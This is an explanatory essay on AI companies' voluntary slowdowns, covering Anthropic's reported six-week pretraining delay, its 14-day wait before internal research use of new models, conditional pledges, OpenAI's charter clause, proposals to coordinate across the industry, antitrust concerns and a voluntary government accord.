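On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

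Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to demand a higher standard than it could then meet. No published pledge seems to have required this. The company had removed its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and under version 3.1 of its policy, it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Amodei's essay also promises that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that depends on the company's own opinion.

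Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. The benefit to everyone else could be much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its other research. They thought their model slightly underestimated the effect, and the estimate leaves out any benefit from better security, one of Anthropic's main reasons for waiting.

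The forecasters were more impressed by a smaller-sounding promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. They estimate that keeping this up while AI was rapidly taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, they estimate delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. This too is a conditional pledge, since each new frontier model triggers another wait, and Anthropic gives up more by waiting as models become more useful for research. Anthropic has kept the right to end the experiment.

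Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's training delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of development, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could help settle such questions.

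A third commenter suggested that the delay had become easier to accept because OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, Anthropic behaved like the leader in the race model, which can take more care as its lead grows. Mowshowitz (2026) writes of Anthropic's wider record, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

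The two decisions are an encouraging sign that companies may hold back without a binding promise. But restraint that nobody could have predicted does little to slow a race, because rivals set their pace by what they expect others to do. Neither delay gave OpenAI's or Anthropic's competitors a reason to be more careful beforehand.

### Promising to slow down if rivals do

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends a conditional promise for measures that would be expensive and ineffective if only one company took them. The company would commit to act once it had assurance that every other leading developer would do the same, and would explain what it would accept as assurance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes commitments of this kind, under which Anthropic aims to meet its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant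 developers are meeting them too.

An escape clause lets a company drop its safeguards only if it finds that a rival is both careless and close behind. Under its new commitments, Anthropic doesn't owe the stricter safeguards until it is confident that its rivals have them. AI companies reveal little about their security, so Anthropic usually can't be confident, and the stricter safeguards remain an aspiration where an escape clause would keep them in force. Independent evaluators inside every company would make Anthropic's commitments much more useful.

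In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI had almost nothing to lose by promising this in 2018, but now it might have to give up its business to help a company such as Anthropic. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, so it can always find that the condition has not been met.

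In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps toward a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic took the first step, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Amodei warned that parts of this step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments.

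OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. An agreement to slow down can help the leader by making it harder for others to catch up, so even a sincere proposal from the leader deserves some suspicion.

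On 18 September, less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

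American antitrust law generally lets a company decide alone to develop its products more slowly, but it restricts agreements between competitors because these can leave customers with worse products or higher prices. Several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement, since none of them has promised to do anything. A formal pledge by one company to slow down if its rivals did, followed by matching pledges from the rivals, would be much stronger evidence. An assurance contract works because each party's promise depends on the others', but that dependence also makes it look like an agreement to limit competition.

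Companies could reduce this risk by making their pledges depend on a government decision. A developer might promise to support a speed limit and to obey it once a regulator applied it to all its competitors. This would also put a body with legal powers in charge of checking compliance. The government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".
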